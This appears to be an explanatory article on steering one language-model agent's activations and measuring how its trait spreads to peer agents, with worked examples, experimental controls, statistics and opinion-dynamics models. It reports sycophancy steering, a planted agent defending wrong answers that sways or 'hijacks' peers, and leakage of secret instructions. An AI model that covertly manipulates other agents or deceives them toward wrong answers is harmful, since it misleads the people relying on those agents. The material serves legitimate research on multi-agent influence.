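# Steering one agent's activations to trace how influence spreads among language models

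## Steering one agent in a group of language models

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, without changing its training or instructions. Experimenters can also use it to study influence by having several language models talk to each other, steering one of them, and measuring what happens to the others.

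An agent here is a running instance of a language model that reads messages and writes its own. The experimenter alters the internals of one agent, called the steered agent, and leaves the other agents in the group, its peers, unaltered. The aim is to learn whether a disposition that exists only inside one model can spread to others through ordinary conversation.

### Activations and steering vectors

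A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model splits the text so far into tokens and maps each token to a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the lists, with each layer revising them based on the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers it computes during this process are its activations. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, passes 1,600 of them per token from layer to layer, while current models pass several thousand.

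Models seem to represent many traits and topics as directions in their activations, so that moving the activations along one direction makes the output more agreeable and moving them along another makes it more formal. A steering vector is such a direction, which the experimenter adds to the activations while the model is running.

The early demonstrations date from 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took a model's activations on the word "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added the difference back while the model continued other text. The model then finished a sentence that began with a declaration of hatred by expressing adoration. Because a single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences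 over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what was unrelated to the trait cancelled out. When they added their sycophancy vector to Llama 2 and told the model that people should eat only dessert, it called this a great idea. When they subtracted the vector, it explained what a balanced diet is.

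Those models are long obsolete, but the recipe has barely changed. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, still use it. The experimenter feeds the model prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, records the activations h at one chosen layer, and subtracts one mean from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

While the steered agent writes, the experimenter replaces h at that layer with

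$$h' = h + k \cdot v$$

where k is the steering strength. A positive k pushes towards the trait and a negative k away from it.

Steering requires little data. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts encouraging each trait and five discouraging it, then combined them with 20 questions to get 200 examples per trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also uses a second model to rate every response for the trait, and keeps only the pairs in which the positive response shows the trait and the negative one does not.

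### A worked example

Suppose a model had three activations at the chosen layer instead of thousands, and the experimenter wants an agent that agrees readily. Two prompts that produce agreement give activations of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two that produce disagreement give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, v = (2, −1, 0). Its third entry is 0 because the third activation has the same average in both sets of prompts, even though it varies within each set.

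The agent is in the middle of a discussion, about to answer yes or no, and its activations are h = (1, 2, 3). In this simplified example, the rest of the model only subtracts the second number from the first and uses the result as the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no").

| k | h' | log-odds of "yes" | probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3, 3) | −4 | 2% |
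| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 3) | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | (5, 0, 3) | 5 | 99% |

Each unit of k adds 3 to the log-odds, so the probability rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A real model may not follow this curve, because it has many nonlinear layers after the one the experimenter edits. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same S-shape for how often a model acts out a persona as steering strength grows, at least over a moderate range. Beyond that range, the text starts to become incoherent.

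Values of the steering strength k do not carry over from one study to another, because k multiplies a vector whose length depends on how the experimenter made it. Adarsh and colleagues used values up to 2 on Llama 3.1 8B, while Bas and Novak used values up to 20 on a model of the same name and size.

### What the peers receive

Group conversations between agents usually run in rounds. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), for instance, each agent first forms an opinion alone. It then sends its neighbours a message with its current position and one supporting reason, reads their messages, and forms its opinion again.

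Adding a steering vector to one of these agents shifts its activations, which changes the probabilities from which it picks each next token. A peer receives only the text of the finished message and computes its own activations from that text, without the vector. This holds even when the steered agent and the peer are copies of the same model on the same machine, provided the experimenter switches the vector off for the peer's turn.

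Text is a narrow channel between agents. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) puts the information in one token at no more than 15 to 17 bits, while the activations behind it at a single layer have a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the gap, since raw capacity is not the same as useful content and a message has many tokens. Still, steering can affect the peers only through what the steered agent writes. If steering changes the agent's activations but not its message, it has no effect on the peers.

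In some systems, however, agents pass each other internal states directly. Liu's survey covers eighteen methods for doing this, and *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, whose agents both reason and communicate through internal states. Steering one agent in such a system could put altered activations directly into its neighbours, which would be a different experiment.

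The peers also influence the steered agent, because their replies enter its context (the text a model reads before it writes). According to the model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, evidence in the context and steering both add to the log-odds. In the toy example, if the peers' objections subtract 2, the probability of "yes" at k = 0.5 falls from 62% to 18%, even with the vector still in place. So steering an agent does not necessarily make it resistant to its peers. How much they influence it may also depend on where the experimenter adds the vector. Adarsh and colleagues add it only at the tokens the agent generates. Adding it at every token in the context would also change how the agent processes its peers' messages.

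### How steering differs from a prompt

Prompting an agent to be reckless is easier than steering it, works on any model, and for some purposes works better. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score how strongly responses showed a target trait, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model (90.8 against 87.9), but for public figures such as Marie Curie it scored much lower (51.4 against 89.1). A steering vector can strengthen a disposition but does not supply facts about a person's life. Steering is therefore well suited to studying how caution or flattery spreads, but poorly suited to tests in which one agent must argue from particular facts.

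A prompt sits in the context, where the agent can quote it or reveal it by accident. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then had to match a given secret to one of two stories. The word never appeared in any story, yet the guesser was right up to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models wrote stories so far removed from it that the guesser did much worse than chance, which also gives away information about the word. Conversation seems to increase leakage. In the two-agent dialogues of *Loose Lips* (2026), leakage of private information rose up to threefold as conversations lengthened from one turn to six. The peers of a prompted agent in an influence experiment may therefore be reacting to hints of its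 instructions as well as to the trait.

Unlike a prompted agent, a steered agent has no instructions to leak, but a peer can still infer from its messages what it was steered toward. For example, a vector for weddings makes an agent write about weddings. Steering's advantage over prompting also depends on model size. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but 84% correct guesses at 70 billion. Many steering experiments use models of about 8 billion parameters, where a prompted agent might leak little anyway.

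Steering strength can also be adjusted continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. Fan and colleagues steered agents by adjusting readable features that a second, smaller network had extracted from the activations, an approach related to the mean-difference method. They offered the agents a choice between a sure payoff of 50 and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. Without prompting or steering, the agents gambled once the larger sum reached about 125. Telling them to be "barely risky" had no effect, but telling them to be "slightly risky" lowered that threshold to 20–25. Two intermediate steering strengths lowered it to about 75 and to 65–70. But when the same researchers had agents accept or reject a share of 100, prompts with worked examples did move the lowest acceptable offer gradually, from roughly 10 to 40.

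An experimenter can change the steering strength k mid-conversation without adding text to the context. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports dialogues in which k alternated, making a character turn cool and then warm again. Ratings of how distant the character sounded changed by an average of 1.40 between consecutive turns, compared with 0.65 without steering.

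Steering can also put a model into internal states that prompting cannot. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the same internal state as steering. The possible prompts form a countable set, so the states they produce are scattered points in a continuous space. For any given prompt, the distance between its state and the steered state is a smooth function of the model's parameters, of a kind that is zero only on a set of probability zero. This difference matters less here because the agent's peers see only its text. A prompted agent can write the same sentence as a steered one, and the peers would then respond to both in the same way.

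*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives a better reason to expect steered and prompted agents to write differently. It compares the two mechanisms and finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts act inside a model. A prompt's effect varies from token to token, while ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token.

### Who can run the experiment

Steering requires changing a model's activations while the model computes them, which is not possible through a commercial interface that only accepts and returns text. *CounterSteer* (2026), which presents a defence built on steering, states that its method needs open-weight deployments and cannot be used through other companies' interfaces. Outside researchers can therefore steer only models whose developers publish the parameters. Developers of closed models can steer their own, and Mishra and colleagues cite tests in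 which Anthropic steered Claude 4.5.

A steering vector is also specific to the model it came from, since models differ in the number and width of their layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps between the activations of seven small models and could reuse a steering vector across them. But building such a map requires access to the internals of both models.

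These requirements don't apply to the peers, which only read and write messages, so the peers can be closed models behind a commercial interface. In such a mixed group, however, the steered agent may be much weaker than its peers, and they may ignore it because its arguments are poor rather than because of the steering.

### Four separate questions

Before any conversation starts, the experimenter can check whether steering changes the agent itself. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a vector against sycophancy at k = −10 reduced a measure of that bias by 58%. Stronger steering reduced it further but made the text increasingly incoherent, so the group simulation used k = −10 for the steered agents.

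The quantity of interest is the peer shift, the change in the peers' measured beliefs or behaviour compared with matched conversations without the intervention. A large effect on the steered agent does not guarantee a peer shift, since its messages may not persuade the peers.

A peer may echo the steered agent's view only while the two are talking, or it may later repeat that view to agents that have never read the steered agent's messages. Only the second case is spread in the full sense, and researchers cannot observe it in a group where all agents read each other's messages.

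A peer, a human reading the transcript, or the steered agent itself might notice the steering, but noticing it is not the same as resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report when someone had steered them. In all five models they tested for resistance, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded more often after this training than before. A peer that calls a message suspicious may also still move towards the position in it, so both noticing and resistance need to be measured in peers.

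## How to isolate the steered agent's influence

Language models change their answers during a conversation even when none of them is steered. To find out what steering adds, the experimenter runs each conversation twice, once with the steering vector and once without it, and keeps the question, the agents' instructions, the speaking order and the number of rounds the same. In the second run, an unsteered copy of the model replaces the steered agent. Removing the agent entirely would be a poor comparison because it would also make the group smaller.

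### The experiment step by step

1. The experimenter chooses the steering vector, the layer and the steering strength k by testing the agent alone, and does not change them afterwards.
2. Every agent privately answers a belief question, such as how likely it thinks some claim is, from 0 to 1.
3. The agents talk for a fixed number of rounds. The vector is active only while the steered agent writes.
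4. After each round, the peers answer the belief question again. Their answers never enter the conversation, so they cannot influence anyone.
5. The experimenter repeats the conversation with k = 0, then repeats the whole pair with other questions, starting positions and random seeds.

The test in step 1 should cover more than the target trait. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings for seven behaviours in four models, allowing a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three knowledge and reasoning tests. On new data, 40 of the 55 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. But accuracy on maths problems, which the limit did not cover, fell by 10 points on average. This drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. An agent that reasons less well after steering may convince its peers less, whatever its trait.

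The test should also use free text, since that is what the peers will read. When Raj had a second model rate written answers from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination didn't follow this pattern, scoring about 2.08 with steering in either direction and 1.86 without, even though the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions.

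The peer shift compares the peers' final answers in the two runs. Suppose there are n peers, and y<sub>ri</sub>(k) is the final answer of peer i in set-up r at steering strength k. The difference for one pair of runs is

$$d_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_{ri}(k) - y_{ri}(0)\right]$$

and the peer shift is the mean of d<sub>r</sub> over all pairs. The steered agent's own answers do not count. In a group of six, a steered agent that moves from 0.4 to 1.0 raises the group mean by 0.1 even if no peer moves at all. The same goes for outcomes in the text, such as the share of hostile messages: the experimenter discards the steered agent's messages before scoring, as in any comparison of a toxic planted agent with a neutral one.

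### Opinion change without peers

A simple before-and-after comparison would be badly misleading, because agents can change their positions without hearing from anyone else. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models the personas of South Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions for three rounds in rooms of six, with three agents on each side. Depending on the model, 41–50% of the agents changed sides. When the same agents were put in a monologue, where each saw only its own earlier turns, 39–44% still changed sides. In five of the six models, the average final split differed between debate and monologue by less than half an agent per room.

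In another control, the agents did not speak and answered the same survey again. They changed 16% of their answers (5–30%, depending on the model), though the rooms stayed close to an even split.

The peers did have some influence. In the study's main model, GPT-6-sol, the debate and monologue versions of a room differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. Most of this difference came from the one question that divided the personas. On most other questions, the rooms drifted to nearly the same lopsided result with or without a debate. If a steered agent pushes in the same direction as the drift, there are almost no other agents left to persuade, so influence experiments need questions on which unsteered groups stay divided.

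Writing at length may itself change an agent. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and answer a short personality questionnaire before and after. In one of two scenarios, the answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points across five traits. The shift was 1.45 points when each agent instead wrote a similar amount alone, and 0.76 when the agents did neither. The difference between discussing and writing alone was not statistically significant.

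Subtracting the unsteered run removes this kind of drift from the peer shift, because both runs contain it. A sealed-monologue run, in which each agent sees only its own messages, is still useful because it shows whether the peers respond to anyone. If they change as much alone as they do in conversation, a peer shift near zero is weak evidence that the steered trait cannot spread.

On questions with fixed answer options, peers seem to matter more. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with rounds of solitary reflection. For agents that changed their answer, it tested what each would have answered before writing any reasoning of its own. Qwen3.5-9B would already have given its new answer in 65% of cases after reading peers' responses, compared with 22% in reflection.

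### Was it the trait?

A shift in the peers shows that adding the vector changed them, but the trait may not be the cause. Any large change to the steered agent's activations might make its messages strange, and the peers might react to that. To test this, the experimenter repeats the runs with a random vector of the same length. In Raj's tests on single agents, the real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length barely moved it.

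But vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, and adjusted the strengths until the disruption matched. Even after this matching, the top 5% of random vectors moved the log-odds of the target answer by more than 2.35, compared with 4.23 for their vector against sycophancy. The comparison therefore needs more than one random vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses five and subtracts the effect of each from the steering effect, while Raj drew twenty for every setting.

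Another control is to rebuild the vector from the same prompts after randomly swapping which member of each pair counts as positive. The resulting vector can still contain much of the trait it is supposed to lack. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of such vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

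Comparing against random vectors also doesn't show whether any strongly expressed trait would have influenced the peers. Steering the agent towards an unrelated trait, such as formality, tests this. The choice of trait matters because *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured 67 behaviours in three models, found that steering one behaviour often changes many others. A vector for risk-taking might also make an agent sound more certain, and the peers might be persuaded by the certainty rather than the risk-taking. Steering a different agent towards certainty alone would test this directly.

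The prompted agent controls for the stated position. It is an unsteered agent told to argue for the same view as openly as the steered agent does. If both agents shift their peers equally far, the view itself explains the shift, and steering was only one way to get an agent to argue for it. The two agents' messages should match in strength and quality, which raters can judge without knowing which agent wrote each message. Quality may well differ. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation steering method beat prompting on the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects.

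Small differences in phrasing probably matter less. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden werewolves among them. The researchers rewrote one player's messages in simpler or richer language, or made them more or less polite, while trying to keep the content the same. Neither change affected how much the other players trusted the speaker.

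The last control uses new peers who only read the saved transcript. Half of them read the steered version and half read the unsteered one. If the difference between the halves is as large as the original peer shift, reading was enough to cause the shift. If it is smaller, taking part in the conversation increased the shift, perhaps because the steered agent answered the peers' objections.

The transcript must keep its speaker labels because they can change the result a great deal. Jang and colleagues showed agents the same counterargument under different labels. GPT-6-sol switched to the argued side in 93% of cases when the argument was labelled as its own previous turn, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it came from an expert and 18% when it came from another participant. A model reading an unlabelled transcript might therefore switch sides much more often than a participant did. *Most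 LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) similarly separates the effect of a speaker from that of a repeated answer by keeping the answer and the number of repetitions fixed and varying only who, if anyone, appears to give it.

### Direct and relayed influence

A peer may change its stated view because it read the steered agent's messages, or because it read messages from another peer that had already changed. A log of which agent read which messages helps distinguish these causes, unless every agent has read every message. The experimenter can instead go back to a saved point, replace a message and let the conversation continue from there.

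Take a steered agent A and two peers, B and C. The experimenter has a steered run and an unsteered one, and can mix the messages that C reads. With invented numbers, C's final belief might look like this:

| A's messages come from | B's messages come from | C's belief |
|---|---|---|
| the unsteered run | the unsteered run | 0.40 |
| the steered run | the unsteered run | 0.45 |
| the unsteered run | the steered run | 0.44 |
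| the steered run | the steered run | 0.50 |

The direct influence of A on C is 0.05, and the influence relayed through B is 0.04. The remaining 0.01 appears only when C reads both. One weakness of this method is that, in the mixed version, B's messages may respond to things A never wrote.

Cutting a link avoids that mismatch. The experimenter hides all of A's messages from C, so A can influence C only through B. But C then has less to read, which could also change its answers, so the experimenter has to cut the same link in the unsteered run. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares deleting a partner's message with replacing it with dummy text in the same format, which separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of receiving a message at all.

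Measuring the direct effect of a single message does not require continuing the conversation. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed one message or shuffled its tokens, kept everything else the receiver had read, and compared the probabilities the receiver gave to each answer. In Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

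*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures total effects instead. It looks for the step that caused a single agent to fail, but the same logic applies to messages in a group. It edits a step, or has the model regenerate it from the same context, and then repeatedly reruns everything after it. But regenerating an early, irrelevant step also regenerates the decisive step after it, so the early step seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose regeneration still clearly changes the outcome. In a group conversation, this would be the last point at which a peer could still have kept its original position.

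Sometimes two messages have an effect only in combination. Suppose a peer changes sides only if it reads both A's argument and B's endorsement of it. Removing either message prevents the change, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this double counting by adding the messages in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Here it gives each message half the credit. Shah tested the method on a simulated two-step failure with a known total effect of 0.91, and it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps.

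### Why a single replay is unreliable

Because a model picks its tokens at random, a replay can turn out differently even if the experimenter changes nothing. Shah notes that hosted models still vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove this randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. A local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it processed one request at a time. But once a message differs, the conversations diverge, and a shared seed no longer keeps their random choices comparable.

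Li and colleagues measured the size of this noise. They saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one player's messages rewritten. To reduce noise, all replays of a day shared the same text up to the first rewritten message. When they replayed the days without rewriting anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes still changed. Rewriting the messages in richer or simpler language changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

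If a vote flips in a single replay, chance is a more likely explanation than steering. An experimenter would need nearly 700 independent votes in each condition for a rise from 14.2% to 18.2% to be two standard errors above zero, and votes within one game are not independent.

### Why five peers are not five cases

Suppose an experimenter runs 40 pairs of conversations with five peers each, and measures belief from 0 to 1. The 40 differences d<sub>r</sub> have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error and the t statistic are

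$$SE = \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.024, \qquad t = \frac{0.07}{0.0237} \approx 2.95$$

If steering had no effect, a result this far from zero would occur about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the peer shift runs from about 0.02 to 0.12.

Although each of the 40 pairs has five peers, the sample size is 40, not 200. The peers in a run read the same messages and each other's replies, so one unusually persuasive message can move them all. If all five always moved by the same amount, four of them would add no information, yet dividing by the square root of 200 would still shrink the standard error to 0.011 and raise t to 6.6.

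Usually the peers move together only in part. If ρ is the correlation between the changes of two peers in the same run, counting n peers as independent understates the variance of the mean by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With five peers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and t would appear to be 5.1. Zheng and colleagues measured correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 in their groups of eight, which gives a factor of up to 1.91. Their groups had no steered agent influencing everyone in the same direction, so the correlation in a steering experiment could be higher.

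*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an analogous example from network research, where a million data packets from one simulation are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends summarising each run by one number, as d<sub>r</sub> does. Extra peers make each d<sub>r</sub> less noisy, but they cannot replace extra runs.

Pairing each steered run with an unsteered run that has the same question and starting positions also makes the effect of steering easier to detect, because whatever these shared conditions contribute cancels out. Suppose the peers' mean belief varies between set-ups with a standard deviation of 0.20, both with and without steering. Comparing 40 steered runs with 40 unrelated unsteered ones would give a standard error of 0.045 and a t of only 1.6 for the same difference of 0.07.

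### Switching the steering off midway

The experimenter can also set k to 0 halfway through a conversation and keep measuring. If the peers then drift back towards the beliefs of the unsteered run, their shift depended on continuing to receive steered messages. If they don't drift back, the shift no longer depends on the vector, but the formerly steered agent may still be sustaining it.

The steered agent's earlier messages remain in its context, and models tend to stick to what they have already written. When Jang and colleagues had agents open by arguing for an assigned side, none later left it. But when the researchers hid an agent's own turns before asking for its position, 47% changed sides. Hiding the turns of a peer on the same side made no difference. An agent might therefore keep arguing for the steered view with normal activations because it has argued for it before.

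To rule this out, the experimenter can replace the agent's old messages with neutral text in the agent's own context and leave the originals in the peers' contexts. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this to one earlier response at a time and then has the model write its later responses again. If the agent returns to its usual view and the peers do not, the agent's new messages are no longer sustaining the peers' shift. Its old messages might still be, so the experimenter can hide those from the peers too and see whether they sustain the view among themselves.

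## What models of opinion change predict for one fixed agent

Long before language models existed, statisticians and sociologists developed simple rules for how members of a group change each other's opinions. These rules predict how far one member can move the rest, given who reads whom and how easily each member is swayed. They are easiest to apply to a fixed agent, one that keeps its position whatever it reads, and they give a first estimate of how far its peers will shift.

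### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest rule in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it reads, usually including its own last one:

$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here b<sub>i</sub>(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

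Suppose agent F gives all its weight to itself and stays at 1, while five peers start at 0.3. Each peer gives F a weight of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 among itself and the other peers. After one round every peer is at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. This shrinks each peer's distance from F by a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.56, and every later round shrinks it by a fifth of what remains. The peers reach 0.77 after five rounds, 0.92 after ten and 0.99 after twenty. A smaller weight on F would slow them down but not stop them, because nothing in this example moves them back toward 0.3.

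Even peers that never read F directly end up at 1. Suppose all opinions have stopped changing and some peers are still below 1. The lowest peer's opinion is an average of opinions at least as high as its own, so every agent it reads must hold the same opinion. The same is true of the agents they read, and so on along the chain. This is impossible if the chain leads to F, because F is at 1.

*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) gives the general condition for consensus. A network reaches consensus from any starting point if exactly one connected set of agents reads nobody outside itself and its opinions do not cycle forever, as they would if two agents kept copying each other's last opinion. A fixed agent is such a set on its own. A second fixed agent with a different view would be another, and the peers would settle somewhere between the two views.

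*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) points out that F only has to keep its opinion fixed for any of this to happen, and doesn't need to be competent or have a large weight.

### Attachment to a prior

Real groups often keep disagreeing. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each agent's starting opinion, its prior s<sub>i</sub>. In the version that Abedini and colleagues use,

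$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\left[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\right]$$

The agent gives weight γ to its prior. It gives a share α of the remaining weight to its own latest opinion and the rest to the opinions it reads.

Once the opinions have settled, b<sub>i</sub> is the same on both sides. Writing p<sub>i</sub> for the weighted average of what the agent reads, and moving the term with α to the left, gives

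$$b_i\left[1-(1-\gamma)\alpha\right] = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)\,p_i$$

Dividing by the bracket on the left leaves a simple mixture:

$$b_i = (1-\psi)\,s_i + \psi\, p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

Abedini and colleagues call ψ the effective peer pull. With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, so 60% of the agent's final opinion comes from others and 40% from its own prior. A peer with a prior of 0.3 that reads only F, whose opinion is fixed at 1, settles at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72 and stays there however long the conversation lasts.

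Of the two kinds of stubbornness, only γ, the agent's lasting attachment to its prior, protects it from influence in the long run. If γ is 0, then ψ is 1 for any α below 1, and the rule reduces to DeGroot's. An agent without this attachment therefore ends up in the same place whether it changes its mind slowly or quickly.

### The fixed agent's share

Because the rule is linear, the group's final mean opinion is a weighted sum of all the agents' priors. The weight on the fixed agent F's position is r, so raising that position by 0.1 would raise the final mean by 0.1 × r. Abedini and colleagues work out r for N agents in three arrangements, assuming all peers have the same ψ.

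In a star, one agent in the middle (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which have no contact with each other. If F is the hub, each leaf reads only F and moves by ψ for every unit that F moves:

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

In a fully connected group, each peer gives F an attention weight w and the rest of the group 1 − w. Let m be how far the peers' mean moves when F moves by 1. The peers respond to F and to each other's movement, so m = ψ[w + (1 − w)m]. Solving for m gives

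$$m = \frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)}, \qquad r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,m$$

If F is a leaf, it can reach the other leaves only through the hub, which gives it weight w. The hub moves by ψw / (1 − ψ²(1 − w)), and each of the N − 2 other leaves moves by ψ times that amount:

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{\psi w\left[1+(N-2)\psi\right]}{N\left[1-\psi^2(1-w)\right]}$$

For six agents with ψ = 0.6 and w = 0.2, which is an equal split of attention among five others, the results are:

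| Position of the fixed agent | Share r | Share without its own sixth | Average movement per peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fully connected group | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The 1/N term comes from F's own opinion, which a peer shift leaves out. The last column divides the rest among the five peers, so it is the column to compare with a measured peer shift. Moving a fixed agent from 0.4 to 1.0 would shift the peers by an average of 0.36 if the agent is the hub, 0.14 if the group is fully connected, and 0.07 if the agent is a leaf. At the standard error of 0.024 in the earlier example, 40 pairs of runs would be enough to detect a hub's effect easily and a leaf's effect barely.

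### Takeover and large groups

Abedini and colleagues say that an agent has hijacked the group when its share r exceeds one half. At the hub, this requires

$$\psi > \frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}$$

In a fully connected group and at a leaf, the conditions are on the attention weight:

$$w_{\text{full}} > \frac{N-2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\psi}{\psi}, \qquad w_{\text{leaf}} > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi^2)}{2\psi+(N-2)\psi^2}$$

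With six agents, a fixed hub takes over if ψ is above 0.4. At ψ = 0.6, a fixed agent in a fully connected group needs a weight above 0.44 to take over, more than twice an equal share, and a fixed leaf needs 97% of the hub's attention. "Hijacked" is a rather strong word for small groups, because r includes the fixed agent's own opinion. In a star of three, for example, a fixed hub passes the threshold once its two peers have moved a quarter of the way towards it.

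In very large groups, a fixed agent's share depends on how its peers divide their attention. If they divide it equally, the share falls towards zero in a fully connected group and at a leaf, but a fixed hub keeps a share of ψ. If F keeps a weight of 0.2 however large the group becomes, its share falls only to 0.23 in a fully connected group and 0.10 at a leaf. Taking over a group of unlimited size requires ψ > 0.5 at the hub, w > (1 − ψ)/ψ in a fully connected group, and w > (1 − ψ²)/ψ² at a leaf. Because no weight can exceed 1, a leaf can take over only if ψ is above about 0.71.

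### How well the rule fits groups of language models

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of up to eight agents on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option. The researchers instructed one agent to defend a wrong answer. They then fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to the reported beliefs, and it explained 85–98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. When they fitted it only to data through round seven, it still explained 77–97% of the variation in rounds eight to ten.

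As the theory predicted, the planted agent had the most influence from the hub, less in a fully connected group and the least from a leaf, and this ranking held across the models. In groups of six, it turned 65%, 33% and 24% of initially correct peers to a wrong answer, respectively. These figures resemble the shares in the table above only by coincidence, because they count peers that switched answers, whereas the shares describe average opinions, include the fixed agent itself and depend on a value of ψ chosen for illustration.

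The fit to the beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because opinions in these groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, and a rule that predicts no further change would also do well on the last three rounds. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) set a harder test in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* by scoring how well a rule predicts the change from one round to the next. Three agents in a ring, each reading one neighbour, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds of revision. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule explained 30–37% of the changes in the runs they used to fit it, but only 4–12% in new runs.

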